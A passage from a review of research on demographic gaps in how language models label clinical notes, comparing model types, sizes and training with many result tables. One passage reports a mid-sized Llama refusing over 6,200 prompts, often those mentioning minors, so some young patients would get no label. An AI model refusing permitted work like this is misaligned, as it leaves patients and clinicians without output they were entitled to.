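| Recent seizures | BERT-type | Race, sex, income, insurance, age | Size not given; no significant difference | Not given |
| Nonprescribed fentanyl use | BERT-type | Sex, race, ethnicity | F1 score: Hispanic 0.71, non-Hispanic 0.82 | 0.50–0.84 and 0.77–0.86 |
| COVID-19 symptoms | Llama 2, 13 billion | Sex, race | Sensitivity: Asian 0.64, white 0.70 | Not given |

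Xie and colleagues found no significant differences in accuracy or in the share of cases missed. This is reassuring about large gaps but not about small ones, because epilepsy specialists had labelled only 1,000 notes and the team used 700 of them for training, which left few labelled notes for any minority group. The later journal article found "little evidence" of bias, according to its abstract in *Disparities in seizure outcomes revealed by large language models* on the European Academy of Neurology's website.

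The fentanyl audit gives some support to the idea that the task matters. Trujeque and colleagues trained models to sort short passages into nonprescribed use, prescribed use and everything else. The BERT-type model scored 0.11 lower for Hispanic patients than for others on nonprescribed use, but slightly higher for Hispanic patients on prescribed use (0.99 compared with 0.97).

Trujeque and colleagues say nonprescribed use is harder to find in general because clinicians describe it in many different ways, whereas they usually record prescribed fentanyl with a dose, often in a list of medicines. The researchers attribute the lower scores for Hispanic patients and women to small samples. If nonprescribed use was as common among Hispanic patients as in the whole dataset, their score of 0.71 is based on only about 22 true cases. The interval for women runs from 0.43 to 0.94, which is compatible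 with a very large gap or none.

The team audited the BERT-type model because it took little computing power to run. A fine-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had a higher F1 score for nonprescribed use (0.87 compared with 0.80), but the team didn't report that model's results by patient group.

### The same notes, different readers

The COVID-19 study also tested BioMedICUS, a system that finds symptoms by matching text against a medical dictionary and applying fixed rules. It doesn't learn which symptoms to report from a hospital's labelled notes, so its results provide a useful check on the fine-tuned Llama 2. This table gives each system's sensitivity for symptoms that patients had:

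| Group | Fine-tuned Llama 2 | BioMedICUS |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Women | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| White | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Other or declined to say | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Black | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Asian | 0.64 | 0.75 |

The language model and the rule-based system both did worst for Asian patients, followed by Black patients, and both had a gap of 0.02 between men and women. The rule-based system had the larger racial gap, 0.10 compared with 0.06, although *Comparison of Large Language Models Versus Traditional Information Extraction Methods* describes demographic bias as a challenge for language models. The rule-based system relies on a dictionary, so it could not have learned prejudice from web text. The most likely shared cause is something in the notes, such as wording that neither system recognised.

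This is some of the best evidence for the third view, although it comes from a small sample. The groups' shares of the test set imply only about 10 Asian and 30 Black patients. The systems were also scored against the same reference labels, so errors in those labels could have produced the same pattern in both.

A larger comparison comes from the team behind the epilepsy audit. Ojemann, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Extraction of Seizure Outcomes from Clinical Notes Using Generative Pretrained Transformers*, compared their fine-tuned BERT-type model with Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model that they prompted without examples. Both had to decide whether a patient was free of seizures. The researchers measured accuracy separately by who had written the note:

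| Author of the note | Fine-tuned BERT-type model | Prompted Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy specialist | 84% | 74% |
| Other neurologist | 67% | 76% |
| Other clinician | 52% | 49% |

The BERT-type model and Llama 2 differed in accuracy by at most 10 percentage points on any one kind of note. Accuracy was lower on notes by clinicians outside neurology than on specialists' notes, by 32 points for the BERT-type model and 25 for Llama 2. The type of clinician who wrote the note therefore affected accuracy more than the choice of model did, at least in that comparison.

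Differences in who writes the notes could create a gap in accuracy between groups of patients even if no model responded to race or sex. Suppose clinicians outside neurology wrote 10% of one group's notes and 30% of another's, and epilepsy specialists wrote the rest. Accuracy would be 6 points lower in the second group with the BERT-type model and 5 points lower with Llama 2. Ojemann and colleagues didn't report who wrote which patients' notes, so it isn't known whether such a gap occurred.

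They also ran both models on 84,675 notes from 25,612 patients to see which groups were more likely to have seizures. Llama 2 reproduced 10 of the 11 significant differences that the BERT-type model had found, including worse outcomes for patients with public insurance and those from poorer areas. For most groups, the choice of model would not have changed the study's conclusions. But agreement between the models doesn't prove that either is accurate for every group, because both could miss the same seizures.

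Compared with the BERT-type model, Llama 2 labelled women as seizure-free too rarely or men too often. The team's earlier audit had found no difference by sex in the BERT-type model's accuracy, so the researchers suspect that Llama 2 treats men's and women's notes differently. Both models classified the same text, so the records alone can't explain why their labels differed.

### Depression in three languages

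The records can also differ in language. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models on English, Spanish and Dutch text from people with a history of depression. The text came from software transcripts of speech rather than clinical notes. Participants spoke about something they were looking forward to in the coming week, and their answers averaged about 30 words. The models predicted whether each person had scored 10 or more on a standard depression questionnaire.

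The researchers used each model to convert the text into numbers, then trained a small classifier on those numbers. They did not prompt the models or fine-tune them in full. They measured performance as the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. The best model differed by language, with MentaLLaMA scoring highest in English (68.8%), GPT-2 in Spanish (75.8%) and LLaMA in Dutch (65.1%).

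GPT-2 scored 16 points higher in Spanish than in English, so the language made a large difference. But the best and worst models in Spanish were almost 19 points apart. BERT and RoBERTa did about equally well for male and female patients, while a version of BERT trained on mental health posts from Reddit scored about 20 points differently for the two. Age generally made more difference than sex.

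These comparisons are rough because each experiment used only 208 recordings and kept about 31 (15%) for testing. Perez-Toro and colleagues averaged five runs, which helps a little. Their results suggest that a ranking of models in one language may not hold in another, but they don't suggest that the choice of model is unimportant.

### What an audit of one model can show

People who favour one type of model can reply that auditing a single model doesn't show how the alternatives would perform. Llama 3.3 missed many older people who inject drugs, but a fine-tuned model might have learned from examples how doctors refer to past injecting. The epilepsy audit of a BERT-type model doesn't show that a prompted model would have performed as evenly across groups, and the later disagreement about sex suggests that Llama 2 did not.

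To show that the records matter more, researchers need to test several types of model on several sets of records. Chaturvedi and colleagues did this, and their table allows a rough comparison. Switching from the private hospital to MIMIC-IV changed the gap for women by 0.12 to 0.20, depending on the system. Switching between systems changed it by at most 0.06 at the private hospital but by up to 0.30 in MIMIC-IV. For Black patients, switching hospitals changed the gap by 0.03 to 0.14, and switching systems changed it by up to 0.02 at the private hospital and up to 0.24 in MIMIC-IV.

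Most of the variation between systems in MIMIC-IV comes from REVEAL, whose predictions there were close to chance. Without REVEAL, the other three systems differ by at most 0.08 for women and 0.13 for Black patients, and the hospital looks more important for women. But all three learned from local labels, so leaving out REVEAL also removes the only system that relied on a prompted model for its predictions.

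Chen and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the third view, because their fine-tuned models had larger sensitivity gaps than their prompted models on the same sentences. Differences in wording could still have contributed if the prompted models classified indirect language more accurately. The wording of the notes would then help to explain which groups had lower sensitivity, but the type of model would still affect the size of the gap.

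## Whether larger models have smaller gaps

A large prompted model can have hundreds of times as many parameters as a BERT-type model, so size might explain some of the differences between their subgroup gaps. Greater size could narrow the gaps, because a larger model usually handles indirect wording better, which should help most in groups whose notes contain more of it. It could also widen them, because a larger model can memorise more of its training text, including the stereotypes in it.

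### What a test of size needs

A controlled test uses one family of models, which the same developer built in much the same way at several sizes. Researchers run every size on the same notes, with the same prompt or training, so that only the number of parameters differs. They also need enough patients in each group to tell whether the gap differs between sizes.

Comparing GPT-4 with BERT does not isolate the effect of size, because the two also differ in their training text, in whether they were trained to follow instructions and in how researchers use them. Any of these differences could widen or narrow a gap. *Unveiling and Mitigating Bias in Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4 with MentalRoBERTa, a BERT-type model trained on mental health text, so the same problem arises. It also affects the Boston experiment by Guevara and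 colleagues, where the smaller models had the lower flip rates.

### Three sizes of Llama on the same notes

*Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* (Thakkar, Silverman and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of model size alone on clinical notes. Vagus nerve stimulation uses an implant to send electrical pulses to a nerve in the neck, usually to treat epilepsy or depression. The researchers used Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters to label 13 symptoms in patients' notes as present, negated or absent. They froze the pretrained weights and trained only a final classification layer, which is neither prompting nor full fine-tuning. The 70-billion-parameter model comes from a later Llama release than the other two, so size may not be the only difference.

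The test set had 362 notes from 23 patients with the implant and 105 notes from six patients who had undergone other surgery. The largest model's precision was 0.95 for both men and women, and Thakkar and colleagues describe its results as consistent across racial groups. The smaller models' results varied more. The 3-billion-parameter model, for example, had an F1 score of 0.83 for Asian patients and 0.89 for Black patients.

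These figures suggest that gaps shrink as models get larger, but the first compares the sexes on precision and the second compares racial groups on F1. The groups were also tiny, with one Asian and two Black people among the surgical patients. If the 23 implant patients had the same racial mix as the full set of implant patients (4% Asian and 9% Black), they also included about one Asian and two Black people. A gap of 0.06 could then come from how clinicians wrote about a single person.

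Thakkar and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and say it can't support strong conclusions about fairness. They add that their confidence intervals may be too narrow, because they treated notes as independent even though each patient contributed 10 to 15.

The study also gives sensitivity for suicidal thoughts at all three sizes. The two groups here differ in treatment, not race or sex, but the figures show how a gap can behave as models grow:

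| Model | Implant patients | Surgical patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.98 | 0.70 | +0.28 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 1.00 | 0.80 | +0.20 |

Each increase in size raised sensitivity in both groups, but the largest model's gap was as wide as the smallest model's and in the opposite direction. The exact values are unreliable because there were only six surgical patients.

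Comparisons of model size have to keep the method the same, because an improvement that came from training could otherwise easily be mistaken for an effect of size. Adding the trained layer raised the 70-billion-parameter model's F1 score on the implant patients' notes from 0.75 to 0.92.

### Comparisons across developers

Earlier researchers mostly compared models from different developers. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support* (2024), Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti tested eight models, from Gemma, with 7 billion parameters, to GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published. They gave the models short patient descriptions that differed only in race and sex, and asked about pain medication, referrals, scans and how a nurse might perceive the patient.

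They concluded that larger models were not necessarily less biased, mainly because GPT-4 and Palmyra-Med, a medical model with 20 billion parameters, both treated some groups differently. Palmyra-Med recommended medication for chronic cancer pain more often to Hispanic women than to four other groups, and GPT-4 favoured Hispanic women for pain after surgery. But the two models differ in far more than size. Eight combinations of race and sex also give 28 pairs to compare for each model and type of pain, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance if there were no real differences.

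Poulain and colleagues also found that differences between groups were smaller on average when the prompt led the models to reason step by step, although GPT-4's differences grew for chronic cancer pain. Part of the improvement may only reflect low refusal rates. With this prompt, Gemma's average probability of refusing medication fell below 0.2%, which leaves almost no room for a gap. Whether larger models have smaller gaps may therefore depend on the prompt.

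Newer models did better on the same pain cases. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, from 3 billion to several hundred billion parameters, on 50 of these cases and six of their own. None of their 1,386 comparisons between patient groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. For ratings of pain from 0 to 10, they ruled out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons on the older cases. Their estimates for opioid decisions were less precise. If even the smallest models have no detectable gap on a task, a larger model has little room to do better.

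In that study, however, the share of responses that gave a white male patient the higher opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings.

*Unveiling Performance Challenges of Large Language Models in Low-Resource Healthcare* (Zhou, Di Eugenio and Cheng, December 2024) reported gaps for GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 when prompted with real patients' data. The table gives the gaps, in percentage points, in sensitivity for the favourable outcome, such as a low risk of death. A negative number means that the model recognised a smaller share of the favourable cases among Black patients than among white patients, or among women than among men. For exercise goals, the racial comparison is between Black and Hispanic patients.

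| Task | Test cases | Race: GPT-4 | Race: Llama 3 | Sex: GPT-4 | Sex: Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year, from notes | 500 | −3.5 | −4.2 | −4.6 | −5.9 |
| Readmission within 90 days, from notes | 500 | −9.8 | −0.5 | −1.9 | −2.3 |
| Meeting an exercise goal, from text messages | 60 | +15.0 | −6.7 | −16.1 | −6.2 |
| Psychiatric diagnosis, from a friendly talk | 261 | −1.5 | 0 | −9.0 | 0 |
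| Psychiatric diagnosis, from a complaint | 261 | −0.7 | 0 | −9.9 | 0 |

Llama 3's gaps in the last two rows are zero only because it labelled every participant as having schizophrenia. In the other three tasks, GPT-4 and Llama 3 each had the smaller gap in three comparisons. Both models did little better than guessing on readmission, with accuracies of 55% and 53%.

The sixth task used 175 medical exam questions about patients from particular ethnic groups. GPT-4 correctly answered 84% of the questions about white patients and 62% of those about Black patients, while Llama 3 correctly answered 66% and 60%, respectively. GPT-4 was more accurate for both groups but had a larger gap, 22 points compared with 6 for Llama 3. The questions differed between groups, so those about Black patients may have been harder.

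### Tests that vary size alone

Researchers have run cleaner tests of size since 2025, but not on labelling clinical notes. Choudhury and Saha (2026), in *SDoH-Aware Narrative Anchoring Bias in Medical LLMs for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, prompted three sizes of Qwen2.5 with 300 medical exam cases. Each case came in three versions, written in different patient voices, with the same correct answer. These are the results without examples in the prompt:

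| Result | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38.4% | 48.8% | 56.3% |
| Cases with the same answer to all versions | 47.0% | 45.3% | 57.3% |
| Cases right in all versions | 19.7% | 27.3% | 40.3% |
| Cases right in some versions and wrong in others | 36.7% | 42.3% | 32.0% |

Accuracy rose with model size, but the middle model had the most cases with right answers to some versions and wrong answers to others. A case can be mixed in this way only if the model gets it right at least once, which the smallest model did less often. Among the cases that each model got right at least once, the share it also got wrong in another version fell from 65% to 61% to 44%, so by this measure stability increased with size. The test changed the patient's voice instead of race or sex, and it had no control edit.

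In *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) included two sets of mental health texts to classify, so their test is closer to note labelling. They added demographic details to the texts and measured how much the results changed. Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters all scored roughly 45 out of 100 for fairness on the tasks where they considered bias most harmful, which included medical questions, legal cases and recruitment as well as the mental health texts.

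Although the average is flat, results differ widely between tasks. On messages about everyday stress, the fairness score was 0.64 for the smallest model, 0.20 for the middle one and 0.12 for the largest, on a scale where 1 is best. The middle model scored low partly because it refused to answer more than 6,200 prompts, often when the text mentioned a minor or a teenager. These refusals would still be a problem for a hospital, because the software would return no label for some young patients.

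Results from outside medicine are also mixed. *McBE* (2025), a test of bias in Chinese, found less bias in larger versions of Qwen2.5, with smaller improvements above 7 billion parameters. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026), 18 models rated transcripts of customer calls, and their flip rates ranged from 5.4% to 13.0%. Larger models in a family generally had lower rates, though not with every increase in size.

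Whether bias rises with model size can depend on the format of the test. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) measured the correlation between size and bias across models from several developers. When the test asked a model to compare groups directly, bias rose significantly with size in 9 of 15 cases. When the model judged each group separately, which is more like labelling one note at a time, bias rose significantly in only 1 of 15.

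Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, asked models to invent patients with particular diseases. About 52% of Americans with high blood pressure are men, but among the invented patients the share was 47% for Qwen with 1.8 billion parameters, 93% with 7 billion and 97% with 14 billion. The overall trend across models and diseases was not statistically significant. Larger models may choose the likelier sex more consistently, which would turn a slight majority into almost all of the patients. This result is a poor guide to subgroup gaps in labelling, which leaves less room for stereotypes than writing a record because the note already gives the patient's details.

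### Smaller gaps and larger ratios

Even when a larger model narrows a gap, its remaining errors may fall more heavily on one group. Suppose a small model misses 20% of transport problems in group A and 30% in group B, and a hospital considers two larger models:

| Model | Missed in A | Missed in B | Difference | Ratio, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 30% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| Larger model 1 | 10% | 15% | 5 points | 1.5 |
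| Larger model 2 | 4% | 8% | 4 points | 2.0 |

Larger model 1 halves the errors in both groups, which halves the difference between them but leaves the ratio the same. Larger model 2 has the smallest difference but the largest ratio. It is still the best of the three for group B, where it misses 80 problems in every 1,000 instead of 300.

Tal, Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Fewer Errors, but More Stereotypes?*, found a related pattern in three families of fine-tuned models, including the BERT-type RoBERTa. The models had to work out whom a pronoun referred to in pairs of sentences that were identical except that one used "he" and the other "she". Larger models gave different answers to the two sentences less often. They made fewer errors of every kind, but the share of errors that depended on the pronoun rose from 20% in the smallest DeBERTa model to 41% in the largest. Most of these errors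 followed a stereotype, such as assuming that an engineer must be a man.

A larger model can also widen the absolute gap while improving sensitivity for every group. In the earlier example of plain and indirect wording, the weaker model had a sensitivity of 0.905 in group A and 0.77 in group B. If a larger model found every plain mention but no more of the indirect ones, sensitivity would rise to 0.95 and 0.80, and the gap would grow from 0.135 to 0.15. Group A would gain more because clinicians describe a larger share of its problems plainly.

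*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for LLaVA, a family of models that process images and text. As model size increased, LLaVA's average accuracy rose from 68% to 71%, but its accuracy gap between groups grew from 3.9% to 7.3%. Accuracy in the worst-performing group generally rose with size across the families tested. A hospital that rejected the larger model because of its wider gap could therefore leave the worst-served patients with more errors.

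## Whether training on medical text or task labels adds bias

Two models of the same size can differ in how they treat groups if their developers trained them differently. After general pretraining, developers often continue pretraining a small clinical model on medical text, such as notes or journal articles, and then fine-tune it for one task. People often describe both stages as "training on clinical data", but the stages could add bias in different ways. Pretraining on notes could make a model more likely to predict the word "man" near "heroin". Fine-tuning could make it label sentences well for a hospital's largest group of patients but badly for the others.

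### Word associations from hospital notes

*Hurtful Words* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2020) is the founding study of bias from clinical pretraining. The team started with SciBERT, a BERT-type model trained on scientific papers, and continued its pretraining on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the Boston records. They could then compare the model before and after it was trained on the notes.

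They gave both versions sentences in clinicians' shorthand about, for example, a 50-year-old with a history of heroin addiction, and left the word for the patient's sex blank. For each male or female word, they calculated:

score = log(*p* / *p*₀)

Here *p* is the model's probability for the word in that sentence, and *p*₀ is a baseline that corrects for how readily the model uses the word anyway. A positive score means that the medical topic made the word more likely. These are the scores for four of the eight topics, along with the share of men among patients whose discharge notes mentioned the topic:

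| Topic | Before: male words | Before: female words | After: male words | After: female words | Men in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 0.129 | 0.317 | 0.616 | −1.247 | 64.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.100 | 0.251 | 0.205 | −0.865 | 56.3% |
| Hypertension | 0.413 | 0.437 | 0.440 | −0.402 | 55.8% |
| Mental illness | −0.414 | −0.164 | 0.084 | −0.263 | 48.4% |

Before training on the notes, the model's scores for men and women differed significantly on two of the eight topics. Afterwards they differed significantly on seven, all in favour of male words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues attribute the change to the notes, where most of these conditions appeared more often among men.

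That explanation doesn't fit every topic. Women were a slight majority of the patients with mental illness, but the model still moved towards male words. Men made up 55.8% of patients with hypertension and about 56% of all patients in the study's diagnosis tasks, so among these patients, men were about as likely as women to have hypertension. The model seems to have learned stronger links between these conditions and men than the notes justified.

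The jump from two topics to seven may also exaggerate the effect of training on hospital notes. Abbreviations such as "hx" for "history" were rare in SciBERT's training text, so it may have shown few differences because the sentences were unfamiliar. SciBERT was also biased before any training on hospital notes. When a sentence described a violent patient and left the next destination blank, it filled in "hospital" for white patients and "prison" for Black patients.

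### From associations to missed diagnoses

An association with male words matters to a hospital only if it changes the labels. *Hurtful Words* therefore tested the clinical model on 57 tasks: predicting death in hospital, and identifying 28 diagnoses or groups of diagnoses, once from all of a patient's notes and once from the first note alone. The researchers froze the pretrained weights and trained a small network on the model's output, together with the patient's age and scores for severity of illness. This table counts the tasks with a statistically significant gap in sensitivity:

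| Group | Tasks with a gap, out of 57 | Tasks where the group did better |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | 13 | 8 |
| English speakers, compared with others | 7 | 2 |
| Black patients | 5 | 1 |
| Hispanic patients | 7 | 0 |
| Patients with Medicare | 33 | 28 |

If no real gaps existed, about three of the 57 tasks would show one by chance. Thirteen showed a gap by sex, well above that number, although the tasks share patients and diagnoses. It is less clear which groups the gaps favor. Women did better in five of the 13 tasks, and people who didn't speak English did better in five of the seven with a gap by language. Gaps by insurance were far more common, perhaps partly because they also reflect age, as Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over.

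The main analysis did not run SciBERT on the same 57 tasks, so it can't show whether learning from the notes widened the gaps. In another experiment, the researchers repeated the pretraining with a penalty whenever a second network could work out the patient's sex from the model's output. The number of sensitivity gaps by sex fell from 13 to nine, but all 20 specificity gaps remained. Associations with sex may therefore explain only some of the errors, but this evidence is weak because a new classifier could still recover information about sex from the "debiased" model.

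### An attempt to separate inherited from added bias

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, argues that most of the bias in a clinical model doesn't come from the clinical notes it was trained on. ClinicalBERT is a widely used BERT-type model with additional pretraining on notes from MIMIC-III. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "black male" or "asian female" into 98 sentences from these notes and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "agitated", "refused" and "requested".

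The audit compares two differences for each word and group:

model difference = probability for the group − probability for white men

notes difference = word's rate in the group's notes − its rate in white patients' notes

Soetan compares the difference between patient groups in how often a word appears in their notes with the difference in the probability the model gives that word. Soetan counts the bias as inherited from the notes if the two differences have the same sign, and as amplified by the model if the signs are opposite. For example, "requested" appeared 8.46 times per 10,000 words in Black patients' notes and 4.49 times in white patients' notes, but ClinicalBERT gave it a lower probability for Black men than for white men. The signs were opposite in 21 of 32 comparisons, including 12 of the 15 about Black patients.

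Opposite signs are a poor test of amplification. If a word were slightly more common in Black patients' notes and the model made it ten times more likely for them, most people would call that amplification, but the audit would count it as inherited. A reversed association could also be left over from the model's earlier training on other text. Soetan could have checked this by testing the same model before it was trained on MIMIC-III, but did not.

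The two differences also measure different things, because the word rates use the race recorded in a patient's file, while ClinicalBERT learned only from the notes, which may not have mentioned race. It could learn that "requested" was more common among Black patients only if something in the notes identified those patients as Black.

The statistical evidence is also weak. If the signs were random, 16 of the 32 comparisons would have opposite signs on average, and a result at least as far from 16 as the observed 21 would occur about 11% of the time. Soetan calls all 32 findings significant but lists only 17 significant results. The word rates for Asian patients are all multiples of about 4.76 per 10,000, which suggests that the sample contained only about 2,100 words from their notes. "Requested" never appeared among those words, and a single appearance would have raised its rate above that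 for white patients and turned one of the contradictions into a match.

The audit shows that ClinicalBERT's word predictions change with a patient's stated race and sex. It doesn't establish where those changes came from, and it didn't test any labelling task.

### Medical literature and medical chat models

Training otherwise similar models from scratch on different text is a cleaner way to isolate the effect of medical text. In *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) did this with three model designs and three collections of text, one medical and two general. They trained each of the nine models on 89 billion tokens. Each model then continued the opening words of Wikipedia articles about people, and a classifier labelled each continuation positive, neutral or negative.

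The models trained on medical text wrote about both men and women in a tone that did not differ significantly from that of the original articles. Several models trained on general text wrote more positively than the articles, often more so about women. The medical models also tended to write more neutrally about people of different ethnicities.

So medical text doesn't always make a model more biased. But this collection consisted mainly of journal articles, which contain fewer remarks about "belligerent" patients than hospital notes do. The medical models may also have written neutrally about actors and politicians because they had learned a dry style. Measuring the tone of a biography is also a different task from finding a housing problem in a note.

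Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, found the opposite pattern in models that can answer questions. They asked 13 models to fill blanks in medical sentences in 15 languages and measured neutrality, the share of blanks that a model filled with a gender-neutral word such as "they". They grouped the languages by how much text is available to train models. These are the results for nine of the models:

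| Model | Type | High-resource languages | Mid-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General | 56.5% | 83.7% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | General | 48.9% | 64.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | General | 42.3% | 59.0% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | General | 37.3% | 30.3% | 26.0% |
| MMed-Llama | Medical | 33.8% | 26.7% | 22.5% |
| OpenBioLLM | Medical | 32.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
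| DeepSeek-R1-Llama | General | 29.8% | 14.0% | 15.8% |
| UltraMedical | Medical | 28.5% | 23.0% | 18.8% |
| Qwen 2, 1.5 billion | General | 22.3% | 30.7% | 11.3% |

The medical models scored well below Gemini, but some general models scored just as low. All three medical models beat GPT-4o mini in the low-resource languages. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test the general models underlying the medical ones, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of medical training from the effects of size or the original model. DeepSeek-R1-Llama, which has no medical specialisation, was less neutral than any medical model in the mid- and low-resource languages. Perhaps many kinds of further training, not only medical training, weaken a habit of writing "they".

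Neutrality is also an imperfect measure of stereotyping. A model that chose "he" or "she" at random, each half the time, would score zero for neutrality without linking either sex to any condition.

### How average loss can favour the larger group

Fine-tuning on task labels can create a performance gap between groups in a different way. Larger groups contribute more to the average loss, so the model can perform worse on a small group when the same words mean something different in that group's notes.

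Suppose 1,000 training sentences contain the phrase "family drives him". Of these, 900 are about group A, and only 20% of them have the reference label "transport problem", because most of these patients prefer a lift. The other 100 are about group B, and 70% of them have that label, because the family often can't come. The model has one weight for the phrase, and nothing else in the sentence distinguishes the two uses, so it must give every sentence the same probability of having the label, *p*.

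Training starts at, say, *p* = 0.50. Each sentence changes the weight in proportion to *y* − *p*, the reference label minus the model's probability. These differences sum to 180 − 450 = −270 for group A and 70 − 50 = +20 for group B, so the weight falls even though group B's sentences push it up.

It stops falling at *p* = 0.25, where group A's total is 180 − 225 = −45 and group B's is 70 − 25 = +45, so they cancel. Each sentence about group B has nine times the effect on average, but there are nine times as many sentences about group A.

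| Probability for every sentence | Loss in group A | Loss in group B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, best for group A | 0.500 | 1.193 | 0.570 |
| 0.25, best on average | 0.507 | 1.057 | 0.562 |
| 0.70, best for group B | 1.034 | 0.611 | 0.992 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the model labels all 1,000 sentences negative. It mislabels 20% of group A's sentences and 70% of group B's, even though training worked as intended.

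Rebalancing the sentences wouldn't fix this example, because even equal numbers would raise *p* only to 0.45, still below the cut-off. A model could avoid the problem by using the surrounding words to learn when a lift is unreliable, but it would need enough examples from group B.

### Small groups and unusual groups

Real data also suggest that being different matters more than being few. Jones, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Imbalance Effects on Performance and Demographic Fairness of Clinical Language Models*, fine-tuned three clinical models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. For each group of patients, they calculated how often each code occurred and measured how far this pattern was from the pattern for everyone. A distance of 0 means the same mix of diagnoses. The table gives the sensitivity of Clinical Longformer, their most accurate model:

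| Group | Share of data | Distance from all patients | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 7.5% | 0.357 | 36.5% |
| Aged 30–49 | 20.1% | 0.095 | 50.0% |
| Aged 50–69 | 40.1% | 0.007 | 61.9% |
| Aged 70–89 | 29.1% | 0.026 | 69.1% |
| Aged 90 or over | 3.3% | 0.092 | 70.6% |
| White | 69.0% | 0.002 | 61.1% |
| Black | 14.7% | 0.026 | 61.6% |
| Hispanic | 5.2% | 0.029 | 57.6% |
| Asian | 3.2% | 0.039 | 55.7% |

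Sensitivity was highest for patients aged 90 or over, one of the smallest groups. It was slightly higher for Black patients than for white patients, who were nearly five times as common. Across all groups by sex, age, race and insurance, the correlation between distance and sensitivity was −0.79. The correlation between a group's share of the data and its sensitivity was only 0.22, which could easily be due to chance.

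Distance from the average doesn't fully explain the differences in sensitivity either. Patients aged 30–49 and those aged 90 or over were almost equally far from the average, but the model's sensitivity for the two groups differed by more than 20 percentage points. Sensitivity rose steadily with age, perhaps because the training data included more examples of the diagnoses common in old age. The youngest group was nearly four times as far from the average as any other, so it strongly influenced the correlation.

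Jones and colleagues compared groups within one dataset without varying the mix of patients. Their results fit both the average-loss explanation and a simpler one, that some groups' diagnoses are harder for any model to identify. An untrained model's results on the same summaries would help distinguish the two.

### Fine-tuning on street outreach records

*Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) makes that before-and-after comparison, though not on a clinical task. It uses records of 471 people in contact with a homelessness charity to predict the best housing each person would reach, on a four-level scale from the street to permanent supportive housing. The sample had about four men for every woman.

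They wrote each person's recorded details out as text and gave them to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, with or without a summary of the outreach workers' case notes. For each housing level, they measured how far sensitivity in each group was from sensitivity for everyone. The table gives the average and the largest of these gaps across sex and race:

| Input | Model | Accuracy | Average gap | Largest gap |
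|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded details | Prompted | 23.2% | 0.012 | 0.112 |
| Recorded details | Fine-tuned | 70.2% | 0.071 | 0.209 |
| Details and case-note summary | Prompted | 30.8% | 0.039 | 0.109 |
| Details and case-note summary | Fine-tuned | 68.6% | 0.021 | 0.097 |

With only the recorded details, fine-tuning tripled accuracy but also made the average gap six times as large. Sensitivity was lower for women than for men in most of the models, and the difference was clearest after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of women in the training data. But generating extra records for women didn't reliably narrow the gaps, so the shortage may not be the only cause.

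The untrained model is also a poor baseline. When prompted, it chose the right level slightly less often than random guessing among the four levels would have (25%). Its small average gap may partly reflect weak predictions, as with GPT-4 on structured records.

Fine-tuning roughly halved the average gap when the input included case-note summaries. The summaries may have given the model details that distinguished people whose recorded fields looked alike, just as the surrounding words could distinguish the two uses of "family drives him".

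The test set, though, had only about 71 people, perhaps 14 of them women, divided among four outcomes. Adding a prompt instruction that pointed out each person's best earlier housing left the accuracy of the fine-tuned model with summaries at 68.6% but raised its largest gap from 0.097 to 0.470. Results this unstable can't show that either fine-tuning or case notes will have the same effect elsewhere.

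### Fine-tuning for patients whom a model serves badly

Training on local labels can also help people whom existing models serve badly. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, tested four medical models of 107 to 354 million parameters on 200 notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. The models had to mark the words that described a medical problem, test or treatment. The researchers fine-tuned one version of each model on labelled American notes and another on Pakistani ones. These are the F1 scores:

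| Model | Trained and tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested in Pakistan | Trained and tested in Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

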